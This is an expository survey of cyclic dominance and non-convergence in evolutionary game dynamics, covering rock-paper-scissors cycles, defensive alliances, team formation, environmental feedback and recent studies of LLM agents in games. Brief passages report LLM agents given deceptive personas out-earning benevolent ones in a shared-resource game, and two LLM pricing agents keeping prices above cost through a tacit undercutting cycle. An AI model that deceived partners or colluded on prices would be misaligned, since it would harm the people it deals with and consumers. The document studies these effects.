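A population can keep changing indefinitely under fixed rules if the spread of each strategy gives another one an advantage. Suppose the members of an alliance can be trusting, cheating or watchful. Cheaters do well among trusting members. Watchful members put a little effort into checking their partners, and they outdo cheaters by refusing to deal with them. Once the cheaters are gone, that effort is wasted, so trusting members do best again. Game theorists call this cyclic dominance. It doesn't require any outside disturbance, such as payoffs that shift with the environment or the date.

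### Rock, paper and scissors

Replicator dynamics are the standard way to model such a population. Let xᵢ be the share of agents using strategy i, fᵢ the average payoff of that strategy against the current population, and f̄ the average payoff of everyone. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Among software agents, strategies that earn more than the average could spread because companies replace unprofitable programs with copies of profitable ones.

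In rock-paper-scissors, let a win pay a, a loss cost b and a tie pay nothing. If r, p and s are the shares of rock, paper and scissors, the payoffs are

rock: as − bp, paper: ar − bs, scissors: ap − br.

With a third of the population on each strategy, all three earn the same and nothing changes. Whether the population ever gets there depends on the product V = rps, which is largest at the even mix and falls to zero if any strategy dies out. Adding the growth rates of the three strategies gives the growth rate of V:

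(a − b)(1 − 3(rp + ps + sr)).

The second bracket is zero at the even mix and positive everywhere else, so the sign of V's rate of change depends on a − b. If a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts (a > b), V rises and the population spirals in to the even mix. If a equals b, V stays constant and the population circles forever. If a loss subtracts more than a win adds (a < b), V shrinks and the population swings ever closer to states in which almost everyone uses the same strategy. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) expresses the same condition through the determinant of the payoff matrix, which here is a³ − b³.

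The table follows one full cycle with a = b = 1, starting from a population that is half rock.

| Stage | Rock | Paper | Scissors | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock at its peak | 50% | 25% | 25% | Paper spreads, scissors decline |
| Scissors at their lowest | 40% | 40% | 19% | Paper spreads, rock declines |
| Paper at its peak | 25% | 50% | 25% | Scissors spread, rock declines |
| Rock at its lowest | 19% | 40% | 40% | Scissors spread, paper declines |
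| Scissors at their peak | 25% | 25% | 50% | Rock spreads, paper declines |
| Paper at its lowest | 40% | 19% | 40% | Rock spreads, scissors decline |

In the first row, rock's wins over scissors cancel its losses to paper, so rock earns zero, the population average, and stops growing. Paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so it takes over next.

Perfect circles like this one are fragile because they require a and b to be exactly equal. *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (2026) shows how an additional effect on a strategy's own success can push the population inwards or outwards. In a finite population, random events also make the swings grow, even when a equals b, until a strategy disappears. If rock dies out, scissors beat paper and the cycle ends. A dozen agents playing rock-paper-scissors would therefore probably all end up using one strategy.

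A cycle lasts longer if lost strategies keep coming back. *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (2015) adds a small rate of random switching between strategies and finds a stable cycle, to which the population returns after a disturbance. *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics* (Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of an evolutionarily stable state, one that rare newcomers cannot invade, to such cycles.

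### What an average can hide

The average share of each strategy can settle even while the population keeps changing. In the cycle above, rock's growth rate is s − p. Rock's share ends the cycle where it began, so its growth rate averages zero, which means scissors and paper have the same average share. By the same argument for paper, rock and scissors also have the same average share. Each strategy therefore averages a third, and anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that the population was at the even mix, although the population never passes through that mix.

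Agents that learn in games often keep changing their behavior even when their learning rules stay fixed. Many learning algorithms guarantee "no regret": in the long run, an agent does about as well as if it had used the best single action throughout. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues recall the well-known result that the average play of such learners approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action. The actual play may still cycle or be chaotic while its average settles.

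When a loss subtracts more than a win adds, even the averages keep moving. Suppose a win adds a = 1 and a loss subtracts b = 2. While nearly everyone plays rock, scissors decline at a rate of 2, but once paper has taken over they recover at a rate of only 1. Each period when one strategy dominates therefore lasts about twice as long as the one before. By the end of a late rock period, the population has spent about 57 per cent of its history near all-rock, 29 per cent near all-scissors and 14 per cent near all-paper. By the end of the paper period that follows, it has spent about 57 per cent of its history near all-paper.

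### Strategies that protect one another

In replicator dynamics, every agent meets every other agent. If agents instead sit on a grid and meet only their neighbours, cyclic dominance can create alliances. Physicists including György Szabó, Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc have studied how these alliances form.

In a ring of four strategies, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1. Neither 1 nor 3 beats the other, and the same is true of 2 and 4. If an agent playing 2 enters an area where agents playing 1 and 3 live side by side, it can replace a neighbour playing 3, but a neighbour playing 1 will soon replace it. An invader playing 4 can replace a neighbour playing 1, but a neighbour playing 3 will then replace the invader. Strategies 1 and 3 therefore protect each other, although each would lose its territory to an invader if it were alone. Strategies 2 and 4 protect each other in the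 same way.

Physicists call such a pair a defensive alliance. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review by Szabó and Gábor Fáth, describes how the two alliances compete for space. If neighbours swap places often enough, each alliance forms its own territories, which grow until one alliance fills the whole grid. Mixing matters because a 1 can protect an agent playing 3 only if it is nearby.

An alliance can also have a cycle inside it. In a model with six strategies, numbered 0 to 5, strategies 0, 2 and 4 beat one another in a circle, and so do 1, 3 and 5. Because the members of a trio keep replacing one another, an intruder that beats one of them soon meets another that beats the intruder. In simulations where neighbours seldom swapped places, one trio eventually took over the whole grid. The alliance is then permanent, although the strategy at each site keeps changing.

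Alliances of strategies can also compete in a cycle, as single strategies do. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014), a review by Szolnoki, Perc and colleagues, describes conditions in which three alliances of two strategies each play rock-paper-scissors against one another. It also notes that cyclic dominance doesn't always produce alliances, even among many strategies.

The strategies in these groups protect each other by accident, as two security programs might if each blocked the attacks the other missed. They don't coordinate, so none of the groups is a coalition in the strict sense. But a designer who introduces a cycle to stop any one strategy from winning could still end up with a pair or trio that no other strategy can displace.

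Adding learning to these models can keep a cycle going. In the basic spatial game, two of the three strategies go extinct when agents move around too much. *Decoding species coexistence* (2025) used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error, to let agents learn when to move. All three strategies then survived at levels of mobility where extinction had been certain. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), learning by predators in predator-prey models tends to stabilize population sizes, while learning by prey often makes them oscillate and sometimes leads to collapse.

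### Teams that outgrow themselves

Coalitions can rise and fall, as strategies can. Axtell (2002), in *Non-Cooperative Dynamics of Multi-Agent Teams*, modelled agents that gain by pooling their contributions, such as software agents that bid together for airline seats to get a quantity discount. A team whose members contribute X in total produces X². Two agents contributing 0.5 each produce 1 together, but only 0.25 each if they work alone.

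Each agent has one unit to divide between the team and itself. Suppose, as one case of the model, that the agents are identical, share output equally, and have a payoff equal to the square root of

(share of output) × (what the agent keeps back).

If the other members contribute Y in total, an agent does best by contributing (2 − Y)/3, so it gives less when its partners give more. In equilibrium, each of n members contributes 2/(n + 2):

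| Team size | Contribution of each | Output per member | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

Free riding gets worse as the team grows. If the members of a team of ten each contributed 0.67, each would have a payoff of 1.22 instead of 0.48, but each could then gain by contributing less. Members do best in a team of four. But an agent working alone gains by joining any team of up to 19, and the members can't keep it out, so successful teams grow past that size.

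In large teams, small disturbances can also grow. Suppose every member of a team of five contributes 0.01 too much. Each then sees 0.04 too much from the other four and cuts its own contribution to 0.013 below the equilibrium level. If all five do this at once, they next overshoot to 0.018 above it, and the swings keep growing. In a team of three, the swings would die away. Axtell proved that whenever part of the pay is an equal share, every mix of agents has a maximum size beyond which the equilibrium still exists but contributions never settle after a disturbance. When pay depends only on what each member contributes, the equilibrium is always stable.

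Axtell then simulated a million agents that differed in how much they valued income. Each began alone and occasionally compared its own team with one picked at random. Teams formed, grew and broke up, and none was stable. Across the whole population, though, the distributions of team sizes and lifetimes stopped changing, with many small teams and a few huge ones. Both distributions resembled data on real companies.

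Free riding alone doesn't guarantee this turnover. If all the agents were identical and already in teams of four, nobody would gain by moving, because a fifth member would lower the payoff slightly. Contributions could also settle if members took turns adjusting them. Differences between agents probably cause much of the constant movement in the simulation, since an agent that values income highly has good reason to leave a team of shirkers.

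### An alliance with no one left to fight

*Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) models how early humans might have moved from ape-like hierarchies to equality. The individuals in the model don't calculate gains. Each has a positive or negative affinity for every other. Pairs get into conflicts at random, and bystanders who notice may join in, most often on the side of someone they have a high affinity for.

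A coalition's strength is the average strength of its members times the square of their number. Two individuals of strength 5 therefore have a combined strength of 20, and they beat a single opponent of strength 10 two times out of three. In the standard version, fighting on the same side raises the affinity between two individuals by 1 if they win and by 0.5 if they lose. Fighting on opposite sides lowers it by 0.5. All affinities fade with time.

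Alliances appeared suddenly. A small increase in group size, or in how often bystanders noticed conflicts, could take a group from no alliances to at least one whose members always supported each other. Slower fading had the same effect. Strong alliances usually lasted once they had formed.

The researchers then let individuals die and newcomers replace them. When newcomers inherited few of their parents' friendships, several alliances coexisted and their membership slowly changed. When newcomers inherited nearly all of them, larger alliances won more conflicts, their members had more offspring, and one alliance often absorbed the whole group.

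Under some conditions, the alliance of the whole population soon fell apart and the process began again. In one run, the dominant alliance held together fairly well while at least one individual remained outside it. It took in everyone around time 5,200, about five average lifetimes into the run, and quickly fell apart. Conflicts with outsiders had strengthened the ties between members by putting them on the same side, but once everyone had joined, all conflicts were between members.

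This alliance breaks up because its members keep falling out, not because of rival offers, as in the bargaining cycle of a game with an empty core. Gavrilets and colleagues estimate that the complete alliance survives if the square of its average affinity is more than about ten times the variance in affinity, which is more likely in large groups with long memories. Based on this model, removing an alliance's last rival might weaken the alliance, at least among agents that remember who fought beside them. Agents that decide by calculating payoffs may behave quite differently.

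### What the non-convergence theorems prove

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that a large class of learning rules can't guarantee that agents will reach a Nash equilibrium, even though every finite game has one. They call a rule uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on what everyone is doing and on its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Most simple learning rules are uncoupled, since agents rarely know their rivals' payoffs. The theorem covers smooth rules without randomness, and holds even when every game considered has just one equilibrium.

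One version of the proof uses a game invented by James Jordan. Three players each choose 0 or 1. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Each player gets 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability.

Suppose an uncoupled rule always led to equilibrium. A slight change in player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium so that player 1 chooses 0 with probability 0.51, say, while the others stay at 0.5. In the altered game, the rule must leave player 1 at 0.51. But player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs, so the rule must also leave player 1 at 0.51 in the original game, where the equilibrium probability is 0.5. Player 1 therefore doesn't tend to correct its own small errors, and by the same argument neither do the other two.

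The equilibrium is stable in the sense the theorem requires only if these three self-correcting tendencies add up to a negative number. They add up to zero, so some small errors must grow.

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) removed the restriction on what players know. They found a game in which no continuous rule converges properly to the set of Nash equilibria, even if the rule uses everyone's payoffs. The game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a six-sided closed loop, and the loop's shape prevents convergence. The paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, also covers near-equilibria. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, no such rule reliably gets players in some games to within about 0.09 of the payoff from their best replies.

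Whether a rule can always converge to equilibrium depends on what "converge" means. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out that a trivial rule reaches equilibrium in every game by picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it. The 2023 theorem rules out a stronger kind of convergence, which treats all the connected equilibria alike. Its exact version also relies on a degenerate game, one with numerical coincidences that almost no games have. For games without such coincidences, Biggar and colleagues describe rules that do converge, but each step is too hard to compute in practice. They conjecture that no rule with steps that are practical to compute can work for every game.

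Neither theorem covers rules that use randomness or remember earlier rounds, and LLM agents generally do both. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds let uncoupled players reach a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomises, whenever the game has one. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) found that with enough players, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) found that giving a rule some extra internal state also helps, though no single rule of that type works for every game.

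The theorems also don't address whether players coordinate. The water cartel would end if its members used a learning rule that converged to the equilibrium of a single day's competition.

### Coordination that never comes to rest

Players can even do better by never reaching equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) reports that in Jordan's game, replicator dynamics end in a cycle of six steps:

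001 → 101 → 100 → 110 → 010 → 011 → 001,

where the digits are the choices of players 1, 2 and 3. At each step, exactly one player is dissatisfied and switches, which leaves a different player dissatisfied. Two of the three get what they want at any time, so each averages two-thirds over six equal steps. At the equilibrium each would get only a half. The players have made no agreement, yet all three gain from the endless switching.

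Something similar can happen with prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Most standard learning algorithms ended up pricing close to cost, although some took millions of rounds. When two LLM agents with different set-ups competed, one sometimes held its price high as an anchor while the other regularly undercut it. The first would then briefly lower its price to win customers before raising it again. Prices kept moving, but both sellers' prices could stay above cost.

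*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) treats price cycles with a high average as evidence of collusion between the people who design the algorithms, because designers who each maximised their own profit would choose learning settings that don't produce such cycles. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that this inference is unsafe for language models, since their set-ups produced a high-priced cycle without being tuned to do so. Steady prices don't prove competition either, as none of the simulated markets in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) ended in a price cycle.

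### Do populations of LLM agents cycle?

Few researchers have looked for cycles among LLM agents, and most of what they have found points towards settling. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave copies of the model Gemma 3 12B one of three personas and had them play a prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds. They then put the measured payoffs into replicator dynamics. Each row of the table shows what one persona earned per round:

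| Persona | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

These payoffs can't produce a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which each strategy loses to another, because benevolent agents earn the most against every persona and deceptive agents the least. The benevolent agents' lead over neutral ones is very small, though. In resamples of the data, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70 per cent of cases when agents could exchange messages, and an all-neutral population was stable in 86 per cent when they couldn't.

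In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, deceptive agents earned much more than benevolent ones. With messages allowed, one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round to their 1.38, and one benevolent agent among three deceptive ones earned 0.79 to their 3.32. Selection in this game would probably settle on deception.

Three fixed personas leave little room for a cycle, because nothing new can appear and beat the winner. Agents that invent strategies might behave differently. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a language model wrote programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. Each new program had to face all the earlier champions, which kept the population from cycling. A program written to beat only the latest champion could win with a trick that an older champion would have beaten.

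The clearest oscillation so far comes from pairs of agents. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran 19,200 ten-round games with four small models. When the agents could not exchange messages, they changed their action between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time. Independent coin tosses, however biased, would produce at most 50 per cent, so the agents were alternating systematically. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, switched after every round in 91.5 per cent of its runs. If half the agents start on each action and all alternate, the overall split stays at 50:50 even though no agent settles.

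Letting agents send a short, non-binding message before each round cut the switching to 18.9 per cent and raised their payoffs. But the switching is poor evidence of cyclic dominance, because it appeared even in a game where one action is better whatever the partner does. The two agents also often switched together, so they weren't taking turns. The switching looks more like a tendency of these models than a response to incentives. All four were small models from before 2026.

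## Can a changing environment stop a population from settling?

A changing environment can stop a population from settling, even with only two strategies. With fixed payoffs, replicator dynamics with two strategies always settle, because a single share can't cycle. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a limit cycle, meaning a cycle that nearby paths approach, then needs at least four strategies. But if behaviour changes the environment and the environment changes the payoffs, the shares of two strategies can cycle forever. Whether they do depends on timing and on details of the payoffs, and some kinds of environmental change make agents settle where they otherwise would not.

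### A resource that empties and refills

Suppose agents share a resource that cooperators restore and cheats run down. Agents do better by cheating while the resource is plentiful and by cooperating once it is scarce. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) models this situation. One of its examples is vaccination. People have less reason to get vaccinated when a disease is rare, but if too few do, outbreaks restore the incentive.

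Let x be the share of agents that cooperate and n the state of the resource, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). Agents meet in pairs. With a full resource, two cooperators get R each, two cheats get P each, and a cheat that meets a cooperator gets T while the cooperator gets S. Cheating pays more whatever the partner does, since T > R and P > S. With an empty resource the two actions swap payoffs, so cooperating pays more by the same margins. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average of the two extremes. Replicator dynamics then give

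dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(P − S) + ((T − R) − (P − S))x](1 − 2n),

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[(1 + θ)x − 1],

where θ is the rate at which cooperators restore the resource divided by the rate at which cheats degrade it. Cooperation spreads when the resource is less than half full and declines when it is more than half full. The resource grows when more than 1/(1 + θ) of the agents cooperate.

Take T − R = P − S = 1 and θ = 2. The equations become

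dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2n) and dn/dt = n(1 − n)(3x − 1),

and nothing changes if a third of the agents cooperate and the resource is half full. Let u and v be small deviations of x and n from that point. They follow du/dt = −(4/9)v and dv/dt = (3/4)u, so they circle the rest point at an angular speed of √(4/9 × 3/4), or 1/√3. One circuit takes 2π√3, about 10.9 units of time.

Larger disturbances also go round in closed loops, because the quantity x(1 − x)²n(1 − n) never changes. The table follows one such loop:

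| Stage | Cooperators | Resource | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource at its lowest | 33% | 10% full | Cooperators spread, and the resource starts to recover |
| Cooperators at their peak | 73% | 50% full | The resource keeps growing, and cheats spread |
| Resource at its highest | 33% | 90% full | Cheats keep spreading, and the resource starts to shrink |
| Cooperators at their lowest | 6% | 50% full | The resource keeps shrinking, and cooperators spread |

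The cooperators here are not a coalition, but the model can still show how much agents would gain from an agreement. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, agents average 1.5 per meeting on every loop, the same as at the rest point, so the swings don't lower their average payoff. If a contract bound all of them to cooperate, the resource would fill up and each would earn 3 per meeting. Any one of them could then get 4 by cheating, so without enforcement the population never settles.

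### When the swings grow, shrink or end in collapse

The loops close exactly only because the payoffs are symmetric. In the general model, the payoffs at the two extremes can be any numbers, and four differences between them decide what happens. Write R₁, S₁, T₁ and P₁ for the payoffs with a full resource and R₀, S₀, T₀ and P₀ for those with an empty one. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, describe the differences as incentives to lead or to follow a change in behaviour:

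- L₁ = T₁ − R₁ is the gain from being the first to cheat when the resource is full, or leading a gold rush.
- F₁ = P₁ − S₁ is the gain from cheating when everyone else already does, or following the gold rush.
- L₀ = S₀ − P₀ is the gain from being the first to cooperate when the resource is empty, or leading an environmental movement.
- F₀ = R₀ − T₀ is the gain from cooperating when everyone else already does, or following the movement.

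Suppose all four are positive. Weitz and colleagues' condition for growing swings then amounts to F₀F₁ > L₀L₁. If the inequality is reversed, the swings shrink and the population settles. Two of their numerical examples show the difference:

| L₁ | F₁ | L₀ | F₀ | L₀L₁ | F₀F₁ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | Swings grow |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 2.85 | 1.5 | Population settles |

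Agents with a strong incentive to lead switch while few others have, which limits the swing early. If the incentive to follow is strong instead, a behaviour becomes more rewarding as it becomes more common, so many agents switch late and the resource overshoots.

As the swings grow, the population moves closer to each of four extremes in turn: everyone cooperating with a full resource, everyone cheating with a full one, everyone cheating with an empty one, and everyone cooperating with an empty one. It stays longer at each extreme than at the one before. In the equations, the resource can always recover from almost nothing, but the lake in the GovSim experiments could not, so swings this large would have ended the first year the lake was nearly empty.

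If cooperating is not always the better choice when the resource is empty, the population settles, but often into a bad outcome. If cheating is the better choice even then, everyone ends up cheating and the resource runs out. The resource also runs out, however well the population starts, if cooperating when it is empty is better only alongside other cooperators. Cooperators can fill the resource, but once it is full, agents start cheating and empty it, and then no agent gains by cooperating alone.

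In the remaining case, when the resource is empty, a lone cooperator gains by cooperating, but an agent surrounded by cooperators does better by cheating. Cooperators and cheats then coexist, and the resource may still run out. In one of Weitz and colleagues' examples, three-quarters of the agents cooperate and the resource still runs out. Cooperators restore it so slowly (θ = 0.2) that five-sixths of the population would have to cooperate to sustain it. Raising a lone cooperator's payoff from 4 to 9 prevents the loss. In this model, a population can avoid losing the resource only if an agent surrounded by cheats does better by cooperating when the resource is empty.

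### How quickly the environment responds

In Weitz and colleagues' model, how fast the resource changes relative to the strategies doesn't affect whether the population settles. Weitz and colleagues varied this relative speed over a hundredfold range and got the same kind of outcome each time. If the resource changed four times as fast, a small loop around the rest point would take half as long, but the population would still circle without settling.

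Tilman and colleagues found that this is a special case. Their environment also changes by itself, as a fish stock regrows or a pollutant decays. A simple version is

dn/dt = ε(x − n),

where ε is the speed of the environment relative to that of the strategies, and x is now the share of agents showing restraint. The environment keeps moving towards the state that matches current behaviour, and this pull damps the swings. A lasting cycle needs both F₀F₁ > L₀L₁ and an environment slow enough for the damping to be weak.

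In one of the paper's examples, L₁ = 2, F₁ = 1, L₀ = 1 and F₀ = 3, so the incentives to follow are strong enough to allow cycles. At the rest point, about 58 per cent of agents show restraint. Near that point, a small rise in restraint reinforces itself at a rate of about 0.065, while the environment damps it at rate ε. The population therefore cycles only if ε is below about 0.065, meaning that the environment closes less than 7 per cent of its gap with behaviour per unit of time.

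A slower environment can also prevent cycles. In another example, nobody gains by being the first to cheat when everyone is showing restraint. The population can cycle if the environment changes at an intermediate speed, but if the environment changes slowly enough, every agent ends up showing restraint and stays that way.

*Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) found that oscillation also gave way to equilibrium when resources were spread unevenly over space, provided they updated quickly enough. Wang and Fu (2020), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback*, describe the same effect in a group project whose organiser raises the return to contributors when few people contribute and lowers it when many do. Contributors and free riders reach a stable mix only if the organiser adjusts the returns quickly. With groups of four and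 one plausible set of returns, the adjustment has to be more than 0.44 times as fast as the spread of strategies.

The simplest kind of shared harvesting never cycles, even though a shrinking stock drives harvesters away and a recovering stock brings them back. Each unit of effort earns the same however hard others work, so the incentives to lead and to follow are equal. Tilman and colleagues showed that the population then settles on a mix of heavy and light harvesting. This holds even if prices fall as the catch grows, because a lower price affects all harvesters alike. Cycles do appear if a method becomes more efficient as more agents use it, for example because they learn it from one another. Software agents that share code might meet this condition more easily than fishing crews.

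Other changes to the model make the population less likely to settle. Replicator dynamics describe only one way of copying successful strategies, and *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) finds that other ways can produce lasting cycles. Shuvo and Kabir (2024), in *Investigating the impact of environmental feedback on the optional prisoner's dilemma*, let agents cooperate, cheat or sit the game out. The strategies coexisted, oscillated or behaved chaotically, depending on the strength of the environmental feedback.

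### Agents that observe and remember

The agents in these models don't observe the resource. Each has a fixed strategy, so the population responds to scarcity only as cooperation spreads, which takes time. *Bayesian eco-evolutionary game dynamics* (Patra, Bairagya and Chakraborty, 2025) gives agents a noisy reading of the resource. An agent treats any reading below a threshold as a sign of depletion, and its strategy determines how it acts when the resource seems depleted and when it doesn't.

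In every stable outcome they found, all agents had come to use the same rule, which was to show restraint when the resource looked depleted and to exploit it when it looked full. Let ω(n) be the chance that an agent thinks the resource is depleted when its true state is n. The resource then changes at the rate

dn/dt = εn(1 − n)[(1 + θ)ω(n) − 1].

As the resource grows, fewer agents think it is depleted, so restraint weakens when the resource is high and strengthens when it is low. If θ is 2, the resource stops changing when a third of the agents think it is depleted. Patra and colleagues found no stable cycles, only rest points at which the resource was full, partly full or gone.

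Noise changed which rest point the population reached, and its effect depended on how cautious the agents were. If the readings are worthless, agents that treat anything less than half full as depleted will see depletion half the time, which is more than the one-third needed for the resource to fill up. Agents that treat it as depleted only below one-fifth will see depletion a fifth of the time and destroy the resource.

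The cycles persist even when agents remember a partner's behaviour. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that meet the same partner repeatedly and respond to its last move. Each strategy sets the probability of cooperating after the partner has cooperated and the probability of cooperating after it has cheated. New strategies appear one at a time, each slightly different from the current one, and replace it if they do better.

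Whatever the payoffs, a population that starts close enough to tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, can keep the resource full. Other starting points can lead to ruin or to oscillation. Mandal and colleagues explored what decides the outcome by adding an outside institution that rewards agents that cooperate with a cheat and fines agents that cheat a cooperator. In their example, cooperating costs 1, the fine is 1.6 when the resource is empty, and the reward and fine are both 0.5 when it is full. The population settled when the empty-resource reward was above 1.6. At 1.5, it entered the same lasting cycle whether the resource started about a quarter full or 85 per cent full.

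The distinction between leading and following explains this threshold. A reward for cooperating with a cheat increases the incentive to cooperate first. A fine for cheating a cooperator increases the incentive to cooperate once others do. L₁ and F₁ are both 0.5, F₀ is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, and L₀ is the reward minus 1. Weitz and colleagues' condition for one-off meetings, F₀F₁ > L₀L₁, therefore holds exactly when the reward is below 1.6. For these payoffs, memory did not change the threshold, although the swings in Mandal and colleagues' model reached a constant size instead of growing.

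These extensions suggest that a commons can oscillate, but only if agents gain more from following than from leading and respond late to scarcity. LLM agents can often read a resource's level directly, as they did in the simulated lake, which should make such cycles less likely. None of these studies tested that. Mandal and colleagues propose laboratory experiments that vary how fast a shared resource regrows and how severe the sanctions are, and the same design would work with LLM agents.

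### Payoffs that change on a schedule

Payoffs can also change for reasons unrelated to the agents, such as the time of day or the season. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learn continuously in zero-sum games whose payoffs follow a repeating schedule. They assumed that the equilibrium stays the same, as when two service providers compete for a market that grows and shrinks with the seasons.

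When a zero-sum game is fixed and its equilibrium uses every action, these learners return arbitrarily close to where they started infinitely often instead of settling. This property is called Poincaré recurrence. Their average strategies still converge to the equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues proved that when the game changes on a repeating schedule, recurrence still holds, but the average strategies may no longer converge to the equilibrium.

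An invented example shows how the average can go wrong. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the choices match, and loses a dollar if they differ. The rule flips at regular intervals, so that player 1 wins when the choices differ. Under both rules, the equilibrium is for each player to choose heads half the time.

Suppose player 1 starts by choosing heads 80 per cent of the time and player 2 half the time. Player 2 learns to choose tails more often, and player 1 then starts to follow. Under a fixed rule they would cycle, and each would choose heads half the time on average. But if the rule flips before player 1's share of heads has fallen to half, the flip reverses every incentive, and under replicator dynamics the players retrace their path. The next flip sends them forward again. Player 1 keeps choosing heads more than half the time forever, even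 though this is not part of any equilibrium.

Each player's average payoff is still zero, the same as at equilibrium. At each point on the path, the players spend as much time under one rule as under the other, and player 1 loses under one what it wins under the other. Fiez and colleagues proved more generally that, with two players, average payoffs converge to the average of the equilibrium values over one period of the schedule. An observer could therefore infer the value of such a game from the agents' average payoffs, but might be badly misled by how often they choose each action.

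Averages are more reliable when the game evolves along with the agents. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) considers a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each strategy earns a bonus that shrinks when many agents use it, just as a trading trick stops working once everyone knows it. The paper treats the environment as an extra player whose "strategy" is the set of bonuses. This turns the changing game into a fixed one, so the existing theory applies.

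Skoulakis and colleagues studied a large class of zero-sum games on networks in which the environment changes with the agents. When such a game has a single equilibrium that uses every action, the agents and the environment never settle, but their average behaviour and average payoffs converge to equilibrium values. The symmetric commons is one of these games when T − R = P − S, with the resource as the population's opponent, which is why its averages matched the rest point on every loop. These games have no separate clock that could interrupt a loop at the same place each time.

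Recurrence is a much weaker property than a regular cycle. Skoulakis and colleagues simulated 64 players and showed each player's strategy as the colour of one square in a picture. A rough likeness of the original picture reappeared within several hundred steps, but a clearer one took more than 100,000. The longest expected wait grows exponentially with the number of agents, so an observer couldn't count on seeing a large population return close to an earlier state.

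Outside change can also disturb a population that would otherwise settle. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Nonlinear eco-evolutionary games with global environmental fluctuations and local environmental feedbacks*, extended the group project by letting business conditions vary. In bad times each extra contributor adds 80 per cent as much as the one before, and in good times 120 per cent. If conditions stay bad, contributors and free riders can reach a stable mix when the organiser's adjustment speed is above 0.29. If conditions stay good, the speed must be above 1.06, so an organiser working at a speed of 0.5 could keep the mix stable only in constant bad times. Jiang and colleagues found that when conditions alternated, cooperation and returns could go round an irregular closed loop instead of settling.

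Random disturbances have a milder effect. In *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks* (2025), a population with a stable rest point kept fluctuating around it within a constant range, without drifting or cycling.

### When a worse environment holds partners together

Cheating also makes the environment worse in the commons, but the same effect can help a small group cooperate. In a stochastic game, the players' actions affect which game they play next. Mandal and colleagues note that Hilbe and colleagues have studied agents with memory in such games. A short calculation shows why it can matter that actions affect the next game.

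Suppose two agents can help each other every round, at a cost of 1 to the helper. In the good game, help is worth 1.80 to the agent that receives it. In the bad game, it is worth 1.20. The agents stay in the good game as long as both help. If either cheats by not helping, they move to the bad game until a round in which both help. Both agents are forgiving: if one cheats, neither helps in the next round, and then they start again. The table shows what an agent earns if it stays loyal, and what it earns if it cheats once:

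| Round | Loyal | Cheats, game always good | Cheats, game gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
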